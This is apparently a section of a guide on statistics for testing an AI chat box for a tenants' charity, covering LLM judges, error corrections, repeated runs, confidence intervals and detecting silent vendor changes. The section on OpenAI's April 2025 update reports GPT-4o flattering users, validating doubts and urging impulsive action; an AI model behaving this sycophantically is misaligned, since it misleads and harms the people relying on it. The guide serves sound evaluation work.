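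A more basic worry is that a judge's verdicts may reflect a general impression of the reply and depend little on the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the medical conversation and reply unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but did so in only 16.8% of cases in one set of replies and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. The charity can run the same check by giving its judge a false answer key. If the judge still passes replies with the real date, it isn't using the key.

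### Rewording the judge's instructions

Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdicts, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* showed in October 2026. The researchers took established grading instructions, had a model write four rewordings of each, and ran all five versions on five judge models and 12 datasets. For example, one version asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

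Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of grades, was 0.89 across five runs with identical instructions but averaged 0.40 across the rewordings. Ten people who graded with the same rewordings reached 0.80, so the new wording affected the judges' grades much more than people's.

Judgments were more stable when the criterion was concrete. Agreement averaged 0.69 when the judge decided whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and 0.26 when it assessed the overall quality of a dialogue. Even so, rewording could change which system looked best. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models, depending on the wording.

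Reviewers gave the versions an average score of 76 out of 100 for how closely they asked for the same task, so a few rewordings may have changed the task slightly. The judges were also mostly older models. The charity's pass-or-fail format seems less sensitive to rewording than longer scales. On tasks with two possible verdicts, the original wording agreed with the majority of the five versions 94.7% of the time, although random verdicts would agree 69% of the time.

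The researchers recommend using several wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them produce it. This brought the judges' verdicts closer to those of human graders, though perhaps partly because it drops the hardest cases. The charity can use three wordings and send an adviser every reply that receives differing verdicts.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Many researchers have a judge model grade every output, have people grade a sample, report that the two agree well, and then run their statistics on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce false positives, which are statistically significant differences that don't exist. A standard test should give a false positive only 5% of the time.

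In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false positive for scores on a five-point scale was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers call "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail grades, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

The likely reason is that a small, consistent bias in the judge's scores hardly affects agreement. It can still produce a clear difference between two groups when there are hundreds of outputs, and that difference is easier to see when the scores have less random noise.

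Arawjo illustrates this with 860 real student essays on four topics. Six judge models scored each essay, and on a random sample of 30 essays per topic, their average scores agreed with those of two trained raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test for differences in quality between topics gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the judges' scores, which indicates a difference. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if none existed.) The trained raters had graded all 860 essays, and on their scores the p-value was 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

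The charity could make the same mistake with contexts instead of topics. If its judge grades replies to angry tenants slightly more harshly, the results will show a context effect that comes from the judge, not the chat box. A judge's bias can also hide a real effect. In an example that Arawjo built from synthetic data, a judge that gave long answers higher scores completely hid a real improvement produced by a plainer writing style.

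### Correcting a pass rate

If the charity knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The observed pass rate $p$ combines good replies that the judge rightly passes with bad ones that it wrongly passes. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate,

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

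and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978. Suppose the charity's judge passes 90% of the replies, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The true pass rate is then 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. Of the 2,700 replies, about 372 are bad, and the judge passed 149 of them.

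The observed rate can be too low as well as too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate at which the error changes direction. With this judge, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 95%, and too low above that.

Low specificity is the main danger in safety testing because it hides failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that occurred. If a judge passes every good reply but fails only 20% of bad ones, a reported failure rate of 4% means a true rate of 20%. If the judge never recognises the kind of fault that occurs, a reported rate of zero is no evidence of safety.

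The correction also becomes unstable as the judge gets worse, because the denominator shrinks and magnifies every error in the other figures. The judge's error rates may also depend on what it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the denominator for one judge on biology questions and got 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. On those questions, applying one model's error rates to both could make the worse model look better, with apparently high confidence. The charity should likewise not assume that error rates measured on calm messages hold for angry ones.

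### Correcting with a random sample

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale. People grade a random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded. The tester then adds the average difference between the human grades $H_i$ and the judge's grades $J_i$ in the sample of $m$ outputs to the judge's average over all outputs:

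$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(H_i - J_i)$$

The charity picks 30 of its 60 questions at random. For each question, the advisers grade one randomly chosen repeat in all nine contexts, for a total of 270 replies. The advisers pass 230 of these (85.2%), and the judge passes 241 (89.3%). The advisers' pass rate is 4.1 points lower, so the corrected pass rate is 90% minus 4.1 points, or about 86%.

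The sample must be random because the tester uses its average difference to estimate the average difference over all the replies. If the advisers graded only the 270 or so replies that the judge failed, the only mistakes they could find would be good replies that the judge had failed, of which there are about 47. The average difference would be +17 points, and the "corrected" pass rate would be 107%. Grading only short replies, or only those from the first day, can introduce a similar error that is harder to spot.

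Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the graded sample contains a larger share of bad replies than the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The charity could therefore add bad replies from earlier tests to measure specificity better. It still can't choose replies by the judge's verdict, since that would distort both error rates.

For either method, the charity must adjust the judge's instructions using other replies, such as those to the development questions, for the same reason it keeps its test questions out of development.

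### Uncertainty in the correction

Subtracting the judge's average error and then treating all 2,700 grades as if advisers had given them would make the result look far too precise, because the error itself is only an estimate from a small sample. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where $n$ is the number of replies the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad replies in the human-graded sample:

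$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator shrinks as the judge grades more replies, but the other two shrink only if people grade more replies. For prediction-powered inference, the variance is roughly $p(1-p)/n$ plus the variance of the human-minus-judge differences divided by $m$.

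Suppose that among the 270 replies, the judge passed 225 of the 230 good ones and failed 24 of the 40 bad ones, which gives the sensitivity and specificity used above. The four ways of estimating the pass rate then compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | 90% | ±1 point |
| Advisers' 270 grades alone | 85% | ±4 points |
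| Rogan–Gladen correction | 86% | ±5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | ±3.5 points |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin and is the only one whose range excludes the other three estimates. With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than using the advisers' grades alone. Prediction-powered inference is more precise than either, and about as precise as 400 adviser grades would be without a judge. All four margins are too small because they are calculated as if every reply were independent, and replies to the same question are not.

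A judge that agrees poorly with people adds even less. Arawjo advises dropping a judge if the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones is below 0.2, and aiming for at least 0.4. The charity's judge reaches 0.44. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades for each condition, so the charity's advisers grade 30 replies in each context. Two advisers need 18 hours in total to grade the 270 replies, a fifth of the time one adviser would need for all 2,700.

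The charity cannot use either correction to identify which replies are bad. This matters for the rules about leaving dates and court deadlines, where a single confirmed failure blocks the launch and a judge model with a specificity of 0.60 would pass four in ten bad replies. For these two rules, a program compares every date in a reply with the answer key. An adviser reads every reply with a missing, wrong or additional date, and a random sample of the others in case a correct date is followed by advice to ignore it. The charity uses the judge model, with the correction, for the rules about rent and about calling an adviser, where it has decided it can tolerate some failures.

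## Repeated runs, sample size and uncertainty

The charity has 2,700 graded replies but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. The five repeats of a test case share a question and a context, and all 45 replies to a question are affected by how hard that question is. If the chat box gets a point of housing law wrong, all 45 replies to a question on that point may be wrong. To calculate realistic margins of error, the charity needs to know how much chance, the contexts and the questions each contribute to the variation in its results.

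### Why identical requests get different replies

Much of the variation between outputs from identical requests is intended, because the software draws each token at random. Testers used to reduce it by setting the temperature to zero, but many current models don't allow this. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports tests in which two OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the temperature setting, while Gemini models accepted but ignored it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 also reject it.

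Replies can differ even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the tokens' scores.

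The order in which a server's chips add numbers depends on how busy the server is, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If the server received exactly the same batch again, it would produce exactly the same output, but a customer can't control or see what other customers are sending.

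These tiny differences matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model's next word was more likely to be "know" than "have" on one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but very slightly less likely on another (46.64% to 46.65%). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1.

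Once one token changes, everything after it can change too. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen 3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size to measure the effect on accuracy. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can shift the score that much. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated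 the variation. The models tested are now old and were much smaller than current ones, so the results don't show how much current models vary.

Vendors could also fix the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open software that does this, which slows it by about 34%. A fixed order would make failures easier to reproduce but wouldn't make the answers more accurate.

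The charity should spread its repeats over different times of day, since traffic affects the outputs. Five identical replies are weak evidence that a test case is stable. If each reply had a 45% chance of differing from the usual one, five in a row would still match it about 5% of the time ($0.55^5$). *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 30 runs of each prompt. If each run had a 10% chance of giving a different reply, 30 runs would include at least one about 96% of the time.

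### What the uncertainty consists of

A tester draws $Q$ questions and $C$ contexts at random from all those that matter, and runs every combination $R$ times. The variance of the average pass rate is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_{qc}^2}{QC} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QCR}$$

The first variance, $\sigma_q^2$, measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_c^2$ measures how much contexts do. The interaction, $\sigma_{qc}^2$, covers the effects of particular combinations of question and context, such as a question that the chat box gets wrong only when a relative asks. The last variance, $\sigma_e^2$, is the chance variation between repeats. The number of repeats appears only in the last term, so adding repeats can't reduce the other three.

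Suppose the charity's advisers grade every reply correctly, so the judge model's errors can be ignored, and the true pass rate is 90%. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Assume that 0.045 of this comes from questions, 0.001 from contexts, 0.014 from their interaction and 0.030 from chance. For simplicity, the calculation treats all 60 questions as a random sample, although the charity drew only 40 at random.

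| Questions × contexts × repeats | Replies | 95% margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 × 45 | 2,700 | ±8.8 |
| 60 × 9 × 1 | 540 | ±6.0 |
| 60 × 9 × 5 | 2,700 | ±5.9 |
| 300 × 9 × 1 | 2,700 | ±3.3 |

At two minutes per reply, going from one repeat to five takes another 72 hours of grading and narrows the margin of error by about a tenth of a point. Using those hours to grade replies to 240 new questions would nearly halve the margin.

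### Where repeats stop helping

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit on real models. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each, and a program judged the results. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between runs of the same problem, then even endless repetition can reduce the variance of a score by at most a factor of

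$$1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

The median of this "variance ceiling" was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by 14%. For the model with the highest ceiling, 1.71, they would have narrowed it by about 23%. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repeats to average out.

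The ceiling would be higher for a test with more moderately difficult problems, or for models run at a temperature above the 0.3 that most of these used. It also depends on what the tester measures. In Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times for each of ten prompts. Variation between identical runs accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave. Differences between prompts accounted for 36.4% and 4.2%, respectively.

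New questions cost more than repeats because somebody has to write them and work out the answers. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per problem that buys the most precision for a given budget, where $c_p$ is the cost of a new problem and $c_g$ the cost of a run:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

Suppose the charity takes an hour to write a question and two minutes to grade a reply, a ratio of 30. In the charity's example, replies to the same question vary about as much as questions do, so the best number of replies per question is $\sqrt{30}$, or between five and six. Asking each question once in each of the nine contexts already gives more than that.

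Repeating test cases still helps the charity to separate the effects of context from chance and to catch intermittent failures, which matter when one wrong leaving date blocks the launch. A test case that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

But agreement between repeats can be falsely reassuring, as Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates with simulated data. The tutorial imagines three models grading 120 short pieces of writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Within a single combination of model and wording, agreement between runs has a median of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability, the share of the variance in grades that reflects real differences between the pieces of writing, is much lower once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable:

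| Wordings × models × runs | Grades per piece of writing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Kishore chose the variances, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about any real model. Even the highest reliability doesn't guarantee good grades. The simulated graders rewarded long answers more than people did, and this bias didn't show up in the reliability figures because all three models shared it.

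### Which questions and contexts the result covers

The variance formula assumes that the tester draws contexts at random, but the charity chose its nine deliberately. If it wants to know the average pass rate in those nine, the term $\sigma_c^2/C$ drops out because the contexts are fixed. The interaction term stays because the same contexts might affect new questions differently. The margin becomes slightly smaller, but the result no longer covers other ways tenants might write.

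If the charity cares only about these 60 questions, the question and interaction terms drop out too. With five repeats, the margins are:

| What the charity wants to estimate | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on similar questions in similar contexts | ±5.9 |
| Pass rate on similar questions in these nine contexts | ±5.5 |
| Pass rate on these 60 questions in these nine contexts | ±0.7 |

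Repeats help most with the last of these margins, which would be ±1.5 points with one repeat instead of five. The charity needs the middle margin, because future tenants will ask new questions. It can calculate this margin without estimating the separate variances, by averaging the 45 results for each question, dividing the standard deviation of the 60 averages by $\sqrt{60}$ and multiplying by 1.96.

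NIST made a similar distinction in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

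Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model that separates stable effects from random variation between questions. For the charity, such a model could look like this:

$$\log\frac{p_{qc}}{1-p_{qc}} = \mu + \beta_c + u_q + v_{qc}$$

Here $p_{qc}$ is the probability that question $q$ passes in context $c$, $\mu$ is a baseline, and $\beta_c$ is the effect of one of the nine contexts. $u_q$ and $v_{qc}$ are random effects for the question and for the question-context pair. Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1.

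On data from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, this approach gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. That precision depends on extra assumptions, for example that the random effects follow a bell curve. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, also uses the separate variances to compare two kinds of task. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Their answers to any one table problem were more consistent, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. When a model fails mainly on certain hard questions, a user could fix much of the weakness by finding them, whereas inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to plan for.

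### Questions from the same source

Sixty questions can also contain less information than they seem to. If advisers wrote five versions of each of 12 legal situations, a chat box that misunderstood one situation would probably fail all five. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows when results come in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group:

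$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 questions are worth only 20 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a small model's score varied from one draw of 100 school maths problems to another. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

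Sharing a source doesn't always matter this much. In a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The common remedy of resampling whole groups from the test itself works badly when there are few groups. With ten templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, and with a single software project they never contained it. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other questions or from earlier systems' results, then multiplying the width of the intervals by the square root of the design effect. The charity could estimate the correlation from its development questions or from an earlier version of the chat box, but its best protection is to write questions about as many different situations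 as it can.

### Intervals for small test suites

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ questions is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. If every question passes, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the system can never fail.

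They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If 57 of the charity's 60 questions pass in one context, the usual formula gives a range from 89.5% to an impossible 100.5%, while the Wilson interval runs from 86% to 98%. If all 60 pass, the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%. A Bayesian method that starts by assuming every pass rate is equally likely gives almost the same answer. Sixty questions are therefore too few to confirm in any one context that the chat box meets the 98% threshold for advice about rent, even if all 60 pass.

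Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates on 15 to 100 items, and advises against reporting any statistics for fewer than 15 items. In the simulations behind this advice, bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items.

The Wilson formula assumes independent results, so the charity shouldn't enter its total number of replies as $n$. As an approximation, it can enter that number divided by the design effect. Arawjo has adapted the Wilson interval to repeated runs but has not yet published a validation of that version. For grouped questions, the only method Bowyer and colleagues found reliable at every sample size was a Bayesian model that included the grouping.

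To compare two contexts, the charity should look at the questions whose results differ between them. Suppose 54 questions pass in calm messages and 48 in angry ones. Eight fail only in the angry version and two only in the calm one. The Bonett–Price interval, a method for paired results like these, puts the change in pass rate from calm to angry messages between a 20-point drop and a 1-point rise, so the charity can't yet conclude that anger lowers the pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's later simulations the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.

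### What zero failures can rule out

A test without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. As with the advertised error rate of Pieces Technologies, the highest rate $p$ compatible with $n$ independent passes at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the chat box answers 60 questions once in each of nine contexts and gets every leaving date right, dividing 3 by the 540 replies suggests a failure rate below 0.6%. But if replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The 540 replies then carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to about 2.8%. If 1,000 tenants a year ask when they have to leave, up to about 28 of them could still get a wrong date.

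More contexts or repeats would hardly lower this figure. With 60 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the replies can never be equivalent to more than 60/0.5 = 120 independent replies, however many the charity collects for each question, so the bound cannot fall below 2.5%.

The 2.8% is a rough figure because the bound depends on how failures cluster. The beta-binomial model, a common way to describe clustered results, gives about 1.8% for the same correlation. If the nine replies to a question always passed or failed together, the bound would be about 5%. When every reply passes, the charity can't tell which figure is closest to the truth, because the results have no variation from which to estimate a correlation. Unless it has earlier results to estimate one from, the charity should count each question once and report 5%.

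All these bounds assume that the questions are a random sample of what tenants ask, which isn't true of the 20 dangerous questions that the advisers wrote. The cautious bound for ordinary enquiries, based only on the 40 random questions, is about 7%.

### The average and the worst context

The charity applies its thresholds to each context separately, not to the average across contexts. Similarly, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from researchers at Princeton, recommends reporting worst-case outcomes as well as averages. But the lowest of several results tends to understate actual performance in that context, because bad luck helps determine which result is lowest.

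If the chat box's true pass rate were 90% in every context, a pass rate measured on 60 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The lowest of nine independent results is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the lowest-scoring context would typically show about 84%, even though it was no worse than the others.

Using the same questions in every context narrows this gap, since a hard set of questions lowers all nine results together. With the variances assumed earlier and no true difference between contexts, the lowest result would average about 86% with one repeat and 87% with five. Repeats help more here than with the overall pass rate, because question difficulty largely cancels out when the charity compares contexts.

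Requiring a system to meet a threshold in every context can therefore block a good system. The charity requires a pass rate of at least 90% for telling tenants to call an adviser when a deadline is close. Suppose the true rate is 93% in all nine contexts and each is tested with 60 relevant questions. If the results are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one context will score below 90%.

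To allow for this, the charity can calculate a 99.4% interval for each context instead of a 95% one, so that all nine intervals contain their true rates about 95% of the time. A context in which 50 of 60 questions passed (83%) would have an interval from about 66% to 93%, so its true rate could still be 90%. The charity should then retest that context with new questions. The new result won't be biased downwards, because the charity didn't pick it for being the lowest.

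Requiring the whole interval to lie above the threshold would protect tenants better but is a much stricter test. Even with ordinary 95% intervals, at least 59 of 60 questions would have to pass to show a rate above 90%. The charity should choose between these rules before it sees the results. It doesn't need to choose for leaving dates and court deadlines, where it tolerates no failures.

### Passing every time

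If a chat box has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and eight tenants ask that question, all eight get a right answer only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), assuming the replies are independent. Researchers write the probability of passing all $k$ attempts as pass^k. Pass@k is the probability of passing at least once, which is almost 100% in this example. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but pass^k is the better measure for a chat box whose tenants each get one reply and act on it.

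The 43% figure applies if every question has the same 90% chance of passing on each attempt. If 54 questions always pass and six always fail, the average pass rate is also 90%, but a randomly chosen question has a 90% chance of passing all eight attempts. The charity could refer those six topics to an adviser, which it couldn't do if any question might fail. With five repeats, it can report the share of test cases that pass all five times. That share would be about 59% if each reply independently had a 90% chance of passing, and 90% if the same six questions always failed and the rest always passed.

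In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency in agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. The other simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier work had checked for errors. They set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it.

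Their measure of outcome consistency uses the share of runs $\hat{p}_t$ in which the agent succeeds at task $t$, averaged over $T$ tasks:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Because an agent that always fails scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still average 0.2, so the score slightly overstates the consistency of unstable systems.

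Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in the study. Others cover whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, how well it handles faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how serious its rule violations are. The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

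Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the more open-ended tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the open-ended tasks it was not noticeably better at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones.

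The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and used a language model to judge safety violations. Its overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted the parts. Still, Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable when nobody does. At the charity, an adviser using the chat box could catch a wrong leaving date, but a tenant reading the same reply at home might act on it.

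## Detecting changes after the first test

The charity's 2,700 replies show how the chat box behaved in the week of the test. The vendor can change the system behind the same address at any time without telling the charity. To detect a change, the charity needs results collected before it happened. It therefore keeps 50 of its 60 questions fixed and asks each one once a week in all nine contexts, which gives it 450 replies a week to compare with the launch test.

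### What can change under the same name

A vendor can train the model further, which changes its weights. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes the tokens' scores. Without changing the weights, it can replace the serving software, rewrite its hidden instructions, change a default setting or route requests to different servers.

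A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Vendors don't intend every change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

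### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April as a stopgap, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version.

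OpenAI's tests before it launched the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

The charity's suite does measure it, because the asker states a wrong belief about the law in three of the nine contexts. If the charity had been relying on ChatGPT, its pass rates in those contexts might have fallen that weekend while the others stayed steady. OpenAI didn't publish how much more often the model agreed with false statements, so it isn't clear whether the 150 replies in those contexts would have been enough to show a drop. The update was live for about four days, so a weekly test on a fixed day would have had only slightly better than an even chance of catching it. The charity therefore spreads its 450 replies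 over the week, at about 64 a day. Tenants' ratings would have been a poor substitute for these tests, since users in OpenAI's trial had preferred the flattering version.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025, although the company had not meant to change the models.

From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The third sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Asking for an exact model version would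 not have protected a customer, because the faults were in the software and routing around the model.

Users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

A user's suite would have had mixed success. At 0.8%, about four of the charity's 450 replies would have come from the wrong servers, and even if all four had failed, the pass rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point. At 16%, the number would have been about 72, which could have lowered the pass rate noticeably if many of them were bad. The routing was also "sticky" (later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server), so a few tenants could have had consistently poor conversations while everyone else, including the charity's testers, noticed nothing. The stray characters would have been the easiest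 fault to find, since a program can search every reply for letters from unexpected alphabets. Anthropic has since added tests of that kind.

Anthropic had further problems in March and April 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant to three changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning, and a hidden instruction to keep replies short. The API was unaffected, so customers who tested only through it would not have detected the problems.

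The forgetting began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. The charity's test conversations run without a break, so they would not have triggered a fault like this. A tenant who goes to look for the notice and comes back after lunch could trigger it, so the charity adds a few test conversations with a long pause.

### A different output and a worse one

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. These results show how much versions sold under one name can differ, though they aren't evidence of a silent change, because OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions.

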